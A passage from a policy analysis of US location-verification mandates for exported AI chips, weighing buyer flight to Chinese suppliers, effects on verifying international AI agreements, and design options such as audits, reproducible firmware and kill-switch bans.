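| Lost trust among lawful Chinese buyers | Speeds it up | Close to zero while imports are stalled; up to 1 million H200s at stake if both governments opened the trade | Fairly high for now |
| Less smuggling into China | Raises demand for Chinese chips, but cuts China's total computing capacity at first | Probably the largest; at most 480,000 H100-equivalents a year at the 2025 rate, less whatever Nvidia's own checks stop | Moderate on direction, low on size |
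| Flight by third-country buyers | Speeds it up | Small until Huawei can export in volume; larger for running models than for training them | Moderate |
| More approved exports | Slows it down | Nothing unless Commerce relaxes its licensing; possibly significant in Southeast Asia if it does | Low |

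## What a loss of buyers would do to chip-based verification

A security mandate that drove only a few buyers to Chinese chips could still damage compute-based verification, because a small amount of unmonitored computing power may be enough to break an agreement. The damage would depend on when the extra chips arrived and whether China let inspectors count them.

### The closing-window argument

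Governments can require a feature in nearly all advanced AI chips while a handful of firms make nearly all of them, but they lose that option as production spreads to countries that refuse to require it. Ansari argues that this makes timing important, after rating 20 proposed hardware measures by how close they are to working. Location checks based on signal delay are nearly ready, but the measures a treaty would need most are not. These include meters inside the chip that count its operations, records that let inspectors replay parts of a training run, and off-switches that stop a chip when its licence expires.

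Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to spread widely. If chipmakers started in January 2027, the features would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari expects governments to lose their leverage over chip production by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one, so the features would be widespread in time only in the optimistic scenario.

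These closing dates are judgements, not the output of a model. Ansari attributes the closing window to three trends, and only one, the spread of chipmaking to new countries, is related to lost buyers. Developers are also learning to train models across many small sites and to get the same results from less computing power, and both trends would continue even if Nvidia lost no more customers.

Deployment may take less than the estimated four years. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued and nobody scrapped old chips, chips less than two years old would make up 84 per cent of the world's capacity (1 − 1/2.5²). Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, so two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. A feature built into every new chip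 could therefore reach most of the world's capacity in about two years.

### How much capacity could leave Nvidia

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 0.88 million, or 3.7 per cent of their combined output. If the buyers of 5 per cent of Nvidia's output wanted to switch to Huawei, they would need 1.15 million H100-equivalents, about 30 per cent more than Huawei's entire output, which already has customers. The gap would be wider in 2028, when Nvidia could make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents and Huawei, using Chinese memory, about 1 million. The buyers of 5 per cent of Nvidia's output would then need about five times what Huawei could make.

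A loss of 5 per cent of Nvidia's total sales is also a larger share of its foreign sales, the only ones an export rule affects. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If Nvidia's sales follow that pattern, 5 per cent of its total sales is more than a sixth of its foreign sales (5 ÷ 28).

Huawei's Chinese rivals add a little to the supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the combined capacity of chips from nine of them at about 204,000 H100-equivalents, or 29 per cent of its figure for Huawei. At the same ratio, they would add 0.26 million in 2026. Doubling the four largest rivals' sales from the first half of 2026 gives a full-year estimate of only about 0.13 million. Using 0.2 million, a figure between the two, brings total Chinese output in 2026 to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

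The next table projects that output at three growth rates. The percentages are China's share of combined Chinese and Nvidia output, assuming Nvidia makes 100 million H100-equivalents in both years. Nvidia will probably make more than that in 2030, which would lower China's share.

| Yearly growth in Chinese output | 2028 | 2030 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 20 per cent | 1.6 million (1.6%) | 2.3 million (2.2%) | Close to Epoch AI's 2028 estimate for Huawei, plus about 0.5 million for its rivals |
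| Middle: 50 per cent | 2.5 million (2.4%) | 5.6 million (5.3%) | An assumption between the other two |
| High: 100 per cent | 4.4 million (4.2%) | 17.6 million (15%) | Near the top of Epoch AI's optimistic range for Huawei in 2030, 12 to 18 million |

Even if China's output grew at the high rate, 5 per cent of Nvidia's buyers would want more than all of it in 2028. By 2030, at the same growth rate, China could supply them using less than a third of its output.

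### When China would reach a given amount

An inspector has to account for every chip in use, including those made in earlier years. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1.0 million of that is rented abroad. The other 1.8 million is in China, where 0.90 million comes from Chinese-made chips, 0.46 million from legal imports and 0.45 million from smuggling. The Chip Security Act would cover none of these chips, because it applies only to new exports.

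China's share of the world's stock is also small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, and falling. That figure excludes smuggled and rented chips. A newer estimate based on customs records is that about 10 per cent of the capacity added since 2022 is in China.

How much sooner would buyer flight bring China to a given stock of home-made chips? The answer rests on these assumptions:

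- Chinese-made chips have a total capacity of 0.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 2.0 million at the end of 2026.
- Output grows at one of the three rates every year, and factories spread it evenly over the year.
- No chips break, and none leave China.
- A location requirement takes effect around the end of 2027. Buyer flight then raises Chinese output by 10 per cent in 2028, 20 per cent in 2029 and 30 per cent from 2030, because new factory capacity takes up to three years.

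The assumed loss of buyers is deliberately large. If a mandate halved smuggling, buyers might have $6 billion to $8 billion a year to spend on Chinese chips instead. That is less than a tenth of the $91 billion of chips that Bernstein expects Chinese companies to supply in 2028.

The table shows when the stock would reach each amount without buyer flight and, in brackets, how much earlier it would get there with buyer flight.

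| Growth rate | 5 million H100-equivalents | 10 million | 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | January 2029 (1 month) | May 2031 (5 months) | March 2034 (10 months) |
| Middle | July 2028 (under 1 month) | January 2030 (3 months) | July 2031 (4 months) |
| High | March 2028 (under 1 month) | February 2029 (1 month) | February 2030 (2 months) |

The date when the stock of Chinese chips reaches 20 million H100-equivalents depends far more on how fast Chinese output grows than on buyer flight. The growth rate moves that date by four years, while buyer flight moves it by two to ten months. The ten-month estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that output grows slowly and that extra orders raise it by 30 per cent. Output would grow slowly only if memory or machines stayed scarce, and those shortages would prevent such a rise. Even if buyer flight doubled Chinese output from the start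 of 2029, the stock in the middle case would reach 20 million only about a year earlier.

A mandate that worked would also remove some unmonitored chips. ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers brought about 312,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 480,000. Halving that flow would reduce China's supply by 156,000 a year on the lower estimate and 240,000 on the higher one. In the middle case, buyer flight would add about 250,000 unmonitored H100-equivalents in 2028 and about 740,000 in 2029. If flight is as large as assumed here, the mandate would therefore add more unmonitored chips than it removed.

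### Why a small share can be enough

If inspectors in 2028 could monitor every chip that Nvidia made that year but none of China's, they would cover at least 96 per cent of the two countries' combined output. Even so, a small share of the unmonitored chips might be enough for a single prohibited training run.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run on 100,000 H100s split across 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out. Even if splitting up the chips made the run 30 per cent more expensive, a government determined to cheat could afford it. China already has enough domestically made chips for such a run, so a loss of buyers cannot bring forward the date when it could do one without foreign chips. By the end of 2026, its stock will be about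 20 times as large as the run requires.

A violation also takes fewer chips each year. The same report cites an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. At that rate, less than three months of algorithmic progress has the same effect as 30 per cent more chips. If an agreement banned models above a fixed level of ability, better algorithms would undermine it much faster than the loss of buyers would.

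In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can prevent such violations indefinitely. They think verification should focus on the newest capabilities, so that governments can understand them and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

A world percentage also leaves out who owns the chips. The unmonitored 4 per cent would be hard to combine if it belonged to thousands of universities and small companies, but China's home-made chips are in one country, whose government could press a few large companies to pool theirs. Washington would also want to check that government most. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that 1 million is enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4. China's home-made stock will pass 1.7 million in 2026, at least on paper, although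 many companies share it and need it for other work.

China's share would matter more if other countries kept training larger models, because developers with the most computing power would probably stay ahead of a cheat. An agreement that stopped everyone else would remove that protection. A cheat using Huawei chips at a single site would still find it hard to exceed a limit set near today's frontier, but much easier to exceed a lower one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

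### Covering more chips now

An export rule would not track most of the world's chips, because it would mainly apply outside the United States and China. If the United States has 72 per cent of the world's computing capacity and China has about 10 per cent, other countries have at most 18 per cent. If buyers of a twentieth of that remaining capacity left for Chinese suppliers, the rule would still cover at most about 17 per cent of the world's capacity. Supporters of a mandate could accept losing some buyers in order to track the others.

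Coverage would gain 17 percentage points and lose one, but the newly tracked chips would be in places such as Malaysia and the Emirates. Knowing where they are would help catch smugglers and would matter for an agreement that included those countries. It would reveal little about what the Chinese government was doing with chips at home.

China would also want to check American chips, and an export rule doesn't help with that. Washington would have to let inspectors in, but they could then cover most of the chips by dealing with very few owners. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

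The bargain is therefore worthwhile if third countries are an important part of the agreement and inspectors can use a chip's location without knowing what the chip is computing. Otherwise the mandate is mainly an export enforcement measure, and its supporters should defend it as one.

### Inspecting Chinese chips

Chinese chips are unmonitored because no agreement lets inspectors in, but Beijing could agree to admit them. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify how a country uses large numbers of AI chips, and only one depends on security features inside the chip. Two use devices that inspectors could add to existing data centres: network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Features inside the chip are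 a particular problem between rivals, because each may suspect the other's suppliers of tampering.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, explains how network taps could work with any brand of chip:

1. Taps in the data centre capture the network traffic, and the operator keeps the records.
2. Inspectors receive only a hash of each record. This is a short code that doesn't reveal the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed them.
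3. Inspectors later choose hashes at random, and the operator brings the matching records into a secure computing room with no outside connection.
4. Computers there test the records against the rules, repeating some of the calculations if necessary, and release only a result in an agreed format.

The draft's goal is a system that engineers could install in weeks or months, at less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, but the design still needs testing. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort.

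If taps work, the brand of chip matters much less than the closing-window argument assumes. But taps work only in data centres that inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared chips as a separate task, and losing foreign suppliers would make that search harder. Nvidia's sales records give inspectors a count that doesn't depend on Beijing. For Huawei's chips, inspectors would need records from Huawei and its Chinese suppliers, and would have to reconstruct years of past production.

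Suppose inspectors could count China's home-made chips to within 5 per cent. At the end of 2026, they could miss 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough for the 20-site training run. By the end of 2030, the stock in the middle case would be 15.4 million H100-equivalents, and they could miss about 770,000. A loss of buyers would raise the stock to 18.1 million and the possible error to about 900,000. Waiting four years would therefore increase the possible error much more than a loss of buyers would.

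Inspection can make up for the loss of foreign suppliers only if Beijing opens its chip factories as well as its data centres. It would have to do so fairly soon, before there are too many old chips to trace.

### Checks imposed by a rival

Beijing may be less willing to agree to chip checks if it associates them with American pressure. Ansari predicts that other countries will reject any system that lets one state enforce the rules, however good the engineering. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, works with the consent of its members and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Ansari also reports that the designers of one chip-based system doubted that fully automatic compliance checks were feasible, partly because countries would see them as violating their sovereignty.

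A location check cannot disable a chip, so this objection applies to it less strongly. But the American mandate would still be one-sided, because US rules would require location checks on chips in Malaysia, while China would have no such check on chips in Texas. Governments may agree to mutual disclosures that they would refuse to make alone. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

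A mandate would damage a future agreement in this way only if it led Chinese negotiators to reject checks they would otherwise have accepted. There is no direct evidence on this. The H20 summons shows that Chinese officials will cite American tracking proposals as a reason to distrust American chips, but not what they would accept in return for something they wanted, such as better chips. Baker and colleagues suggest such a trade, in which checks on how customers use exported chips could replace some blanket bans. The Chip Security Act would require checks without promising China any chips in return.

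A mandate could also make an agreement easier, because running location checks in dozens of countries would show how often they fail by accident and how people try to cheat them. Ansari recommends starting now on common standards for chip registries and hardware security, before the more ambitious measures are ready. But the experience would help a treaty only if Washington and Nvidia shared the design and the results with governments that trust neither of them.

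## Designing chip security requirements that lose few buyers

A location check costs only a few dollars per chip, so a buyer who leaves over one probably fears spying, a remote shutdown or harsher conditions later. Policymakers can ease some of these fears by choosing a less intrusive method or letting outsiders inspect it. Some of these choices make smuggling harder to detect, while others have almost no downside.

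Congress may leave most of these choices to the Commerce Department. In June 2026 Representative Huizenga proposed adding a new version of the Chip Security Act to the defence bill. This version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would require Commerce to report on possible mechanisms within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and issue final ones within a year. It would also let Commerce vary the mechanism by region and company. The final defence bill may differ, but if it keeps this structure, officials will decide in 2027 how intrusive the requirement is.

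### Signals, audits and sworn statements

The June text lets Commerce accept any of three named methods, or another that gives similar confidence:

| Method | What the buyer must accept | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signals to a landmark server | An outside connection and a program that answers challenges | Chips in transit or storage |
| On-site audit | Inspectors in the building | Chips that leave between visits |
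| Sworn statement | Record-keeping and legal liability | Chips whose owner lies |

Signals give the earliest warning, but they don't suit every site. CSIS notes that some operators deliberately keep data centres off the internet and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that sends no signal may not have been smuggled. Suppose 1 per cent of a million exported chips send no signal on a given day, and 0.1 per cent still send none a week later (both figures are invented). Investigating at once would involve 10,000 chips, while waiting a week would reduce that to 1,000. The delay spares honest buyers a lot of trouble, but it also gives smugglers another week before anyone investigates.

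Audits can be much better than the inspections that dummy servers allegedly fooled in the Super Micro case. An auditor could choose chips at random and have each one sign a new challenge on the spot. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing and the auditor tests *n* of them, then

chance of finding a missing chip ≈ 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a site lists 10,000 chips but 500 are missing, testing 60 of the listed chips gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). This works only if the operator can't borrow chips for the day of the inspection. Rehman therefore wants random visits alongside scheduled ones, as in nuclear inspections.

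A sworn statement is the least demanding option for the buyer. The June text extends it beyond American companies to others that Commerce judges reliable. But its condition still mentions only American companies' control of the chips, so an Emirati cloud company couldn't be sure of qualifying.

### Software, firmware or new hardware

A check built into ordinary software is the easiest for a buyer to inspect and remove. Firmware, the low-level code that runs inside the chip, is harder to remove but also harder to inspect. New circuits could resist physical tampering best, but a buyer cannot realistically examine billions of transistors for a hidden function. New circuits would also take the longest to add, since CSIS estimates that major design changes take two to three years, well beyond the bill's one-year deadline.

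Software may be enough to catch smugglers. The CAIS Action Fund argues that a software update could extend the identity checks already in modern chips to cover location, without adding hardware weaknesses. A bug in the new software could still expose a data centre, so that software should do as little as possible. The June text doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes for location checks, which avoids the most alarming option but gives weaker protection against a state that can take chips apart.

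### Location data and who keeps it

The original bill required determining a chip's location, but the June text requires determining only whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or another that Commerce adds. For a chip in Malaysia, a landmark server could therefore report "not in China" and discard the measurements. A country-level answer would hide the site's exact position, but it would not reveal a resale to a front company in the same city.

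Commerce would undo much of this privacy if it used its optional power under the bill to record each exported chip's location and user. Rehman wants to make this record compulsory. The bill doesn't say how long Commerce may keep the data or which other federal agencies may use it. It applies the confidentiality rule in existing export law, which generally keeps licence information from the public but would do little to reassure a foreign ministry worried about American intelligence agencies.

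Its other privacy provisions are modest. Commerce must propose how the rule would work in countries with data localisation laws, which require certain data to stay in the country. If Commerce later develops more advanced mechanisms, it must prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks.

Nvidia currently measures signal delays with its own servers, so a buyer has to trust Nvidia with the results. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned implementation plan, suggests renting landmark servers from several cloud providers and using a method that stays accurate even if some servers are compromised. It cites research in which 80 servers were used to locate devices in Europe to within about 100 km. Spreading the servers among companies in different countries would make it harder for any one government to falsify a result.

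A buyer's own government could also keep the measurements and report only failures to BIS. That would probably reassure many buyers, but a government that tolerated smuggling could hide failures. Letting BIS audit a random sample of sites would limit this risk without giving BIS all the data.

### Who must comply, and what they get in return

Smugglers won't join a voluntary scheme, but a rule for every exported chip burdens many buyers who pose little risk. The June text allows a compromise. For example, Commerce could accept sworn statements in Germany but require signals in Malaysia. This would lose fewer European customers, but smugglers could move to the countries with lighter checks. It would also create tiers of countries, which governments resented in the AI Diffusion Rule. Basing the stricter checks on a company's record rather than its country would cause less offence.

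The rule should also apply equally to all sellers. If Nvidia alone required tracking, wary buyers and smugglers could switch to AMD. The bill would cover data centre chips from both companies, and Google could vouch for the AI chips in its own data centres. Chip designers in allied countries are harder to regulate. A foreign direct product rule could cover many of their chips, but it would give those firms another reason to remove American technology from their products, as European satellite makers tried to do. If allied governments adopted an equivalent rule, smugglers would have fewer options and there would be less resentment, though negotiating one could take years.

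Faster licences are the most obvious reward for accepting a check. The U.S. House draft of July 2025 suggested quicker processing for chips with enhanced security mechanisms. The June text omits that suggestion, and under it Commerce would develop unspecified incentives and recommend any changes that would make exports more flexible. Commerce could promise buyers who pass the check a decision within 30 days, without promising approval, though officials would still need to investigate ownership.

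A longer phase-in gives outsiders time to test the software, but it also lets smugglers stock up on chips without checks. If Congress passes the bill this December, Commerce could take until late 2030 to require enhanced mechanisms. Buyers in 2028 would then face two more years of uncertainty about the next requirements. Installed chips would be fairly safe because the new rules would apply when someone exports or transfers a chip. Commerce could reduce the remaining worry by publishing an early list of features it will not require.

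### Why a promise about firmware is hard to believe

Suppose Nvidia publishes the code for a location check, and a European laboratory confirms that the code only answers challenges. A buyer then installs 10,000 chips. Two years later, during a dispute with Washington, Nvidia replaces the tested code with an update that can also shut the chips down.

Economists call this a commitment problem. A promise is hard to believe if whoever makes it can break it later and may have a reason to. Nvidia may sincerely oppose kill switches, but buyers also have to consider what the US government could order it to do.

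NVIDIA introduced its monitoring software as optional in December 2025, and within a year it announced that many foreign cloud companies would have to use it. The change didn't add a kill switch, but it shows that a buyer who plans to keep chips for five years has little assurance that an optional feature will stay optional.

The US government has rejected similar assurances from a foreign supplier. Before banning antivirus software from Russia's Kaspersky in June 2024, the Commerce Department considered the company's proposals for reducing the risk. According to Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024), Commerce found that none of them would have addressed the technical risks, because Kaspersky could still have installed malicious software or withheld critical updates. Antivirus software needs much deeper access to a computer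 than a location check does, and Commerce was also worried about Russian law. Even so, a foreign government could apply the same reasoning to American firmware.

Buyers' one defence is that data centre operators can generally test an update before installing it, or refuse it. But refusing updates for long is dangerous because it leaves known security flaws unpatched, and it doesn't protect against a function hidden in the chip from the start.

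### Making the promise easier to believe

Publishing the code is the easiest step, and Nvidia has done this for its Fleet Intelligence agent, which can read data from a server but cannot change its settings. Customers can also save sample output locally to see what the agent collects. The chip's firmware matters more when checking for a kill switch, and Nvidia distributes it mainly as compiled files that outsiders cannot easily read. Cisco let customers examine its source code after the Snowden leaks, with no clear effect on sales.

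Outsiders then need to show that the published code produces the software in use. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, so a single changed instruction would show up. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* explains that without one, a supplier could give inspectors a clean version and install another in customers' networks.

Britain's inspections of Huawei show how hard it can be to match source code to the software in use. In 2019, nine years after the inspection centre opened, its oversight board could give "only limited assurance" because inspectors could not trace the code they examined to the software running in British networks, Tech Monitor reported. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) later reported considerable progress on this problem during 2020 but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. A location program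 would be far smaller than a telecom network's software, so reproducing it from source code should be much easier. Reproducing all of an AI chip's firmware would be a bigger job, and no major chipmaker appears to offer it.

The buyer must also confirm that the chip is running the approved firmware file. Nvidia's attestation service checks a signed fingerprint of the firmware, but only against Nvidia's own reference values, so it helps detect tampering by hackers but not by Nvidia itself. The check would be far more convincing if an outside laboratory could build the same firmware and publish the expected fingerprint.

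Requiring several signatures on firmware updates would address the commitment problem most directly. Today the chipmaker's signature is usually enough. An update could instead need signatures from the chipmaker, an independent laboratory and a body representing customers. If the signers were in different countries, an order to one company would no longer be enough to change the firmware. But any of the three could block an urgent security fix. Requiring only two of the three signatures would make fixes easier, though two American signers could then overrule the third.

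A limited version of this exists in Caliptra, an open-source security component developed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Caliptra can require both the manufacturer's and the chip owner's signatures on its own firmware, but not on all the other code in the chip. Giving an outside body a veto over an AI chip's updates is still a proposal.

Legal limits could address risks that the technology can't. Congress could forbid Commerce to require kill switches or to order a chipmaker to disable lawfully exported chips, and contracts could make the seller pay if it disabled them anyway. The June text is weaker because it keeps the 2025 draft's disclaimer, which doesn't ban kill switches, and preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. Turning the disclaimer into a prohibition would not weaken detection. A later Congress could repeal the prohibition, so it would reassure buyers most if they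 could also inspect the updates.

### Four published designs

Conditional access, in which a security feature earns a chip easier export terms, was already the main idea of *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a 2024 working paper from the Center for a New American Security. It recommended that the Commerce Department define a set of features and exempt chips that had them from new restrictions. It called for location checks straight away and more research on two stronger measures: offline licensing, and a limit on how many chips can communicate at high speed, to prevent large training runs.

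Five months later, the first Chip Security Act made location checks compulsory and offered no exemption in return. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes something closer to the original bargain. Certified chips would carry privacy-preserving location checks for oversight, and possibly offline licences for enforcement. The location check would alarm buyers much less than the licence, so a rule requiring both could lose buyers who would have accepted the check alone.

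*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar 2026, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) avoids this by proposing only methods that detect violations. Routine monitoring would rely on signals, and an anomaly would trigger a video inspection or a visit. Video is cheaper than a visit, but an operator could stage the scene or fake the footage with AI. BIS, the exporter or an accredited private auditor could do the work, though no accreditation system exists yet. Separate checks would cover who owns the buyer and whether its stated purpose fits its business. This design could start within about a year and would probably lose the fewest buyers, but it will only work if someone follows up on the alerts.

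At the other extreme, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, open-source processor that checks what the chip does. Chip owners could set the rules themselves, or a group of states could set them jointly. Opening the enclosure would erase the chip's secret keys, and nobody could trigger the erasure remotely. This design would be much harder for one government to abuse, and it could verify claims about training that a location check cannot.

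The second processor could also stop the chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring a firmware update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, without which the second processor would block the chip. Whoever controlled the updates could therefore disable chips by withholding an update, much as Commerce feared that Kaspersky might withhold its updates. Requiring several states to agree on rule changes doesn't solve this if one of them can block every update. Petrie and colleagues also list the option of having the chip always allow certain workloads, which would limit the damage. The design still needs a lot of research, and it makes more sense for a treaty than for an export rule that one country imposes.

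CSIS prefers voluntary verification and wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, to review the technology with industry and allies before Congress mandates anything. The June text also orders a study and public consultation before a mandate, but Commerce would lead the study and the mandate would follow within months. A NIST review would give foreign buyers more reason to trust the method, especially if their own experts took part. Waiting for it would let smuggling continue, so Commerce could begin with audits and add signals after the review.

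### One rule, three buyers

Suppose Commerce adopts a fairly gentle rule. A small program responds once a day to landmark servers, which report only whether the chip could be in a destination of concern. Buyers may choose surprise audits instead. Outsiders can reproduce the program, the law bans kill switches, and BIS decides licence applications from compliant buyers within 30 days.

A Gulf cloud company that still needs export licences would probably like this rule. If it planned to rent out 20,000 chips at $3 an hour each, they would earn about $43 million a month when fully booked, so getting a licence three months sooner would be worth almost $130 million in revenue. The check would cost $140,000, or $7 a chip. The company would also want protection from a shutdown and privacy for its customers' data, but the quicker licence matters most. If BIS began missing its 30-day deadline, the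 rule would lose much of its appeal.

A European ministry buying 500 chips for confidential records usually doesn't need a licence, so faster licensing is worth little to it. Its computers may also have no internet connection, so it would probably choose audits, preferably by inspectors from its own country, and want any location data kept under European law. Reproducible firmware and a say over updates would reassure it more than a promise from Nvidia. If it still distrusted the hardware, it would have few good alternatives, so it might keep its most sensitive work off AI chips.

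The rule works worst for a Chinese company licensed to buy H200s. Its chips are supposed to be in China, which is also a destination of concern, so a country-level check cannot tell lawful use from diversion. To detect a transfer to a military laboratory in the same city, BIS would need exact locations, frequent audits or information about users. Chinese buyers, who have the most reason to distrust Washington, would therefore face the most intrusive checks. *Location Verification for AI Chips* adds that China's internet controls and network layout may make delay measurements less accurate there.

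| Feature | Gulf cloud company | European ministry | Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster US licences | Very valuable | Little value | Little value while Beijing blocks imports |
| Country-level check | Acceptable | Acceptable if its network allows it | Cannot show diversion within China |
| Audits instead of signals | Useful for private sites | Probably the best option | Needs Beijing's consent |
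| Reproducible code | Helpful | Very important | May reassure engineers, but not necessarily officials |
| Ban on kill switches | Important | Important | Washington could repeal it in a crisis |

Beijing could keep the chips out of the country even if Chinese engineers inspected the code and were satisfied, and their company badly wanted the chips. Better software wouldn't change Beijing's wish to build up domestic suppliers, though open code would at least make a false accusation harder to sustain.

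Beijing might find checks easier to accept in a mutual agreement. Harack and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each country would install simple verification devices in its data centres, and a jointly checked facility would analyse the results without revealing private data. The arrangement could also cover Chinese chips, so Beijing would not have to choose between accepting inspections and replacing Nvidia.
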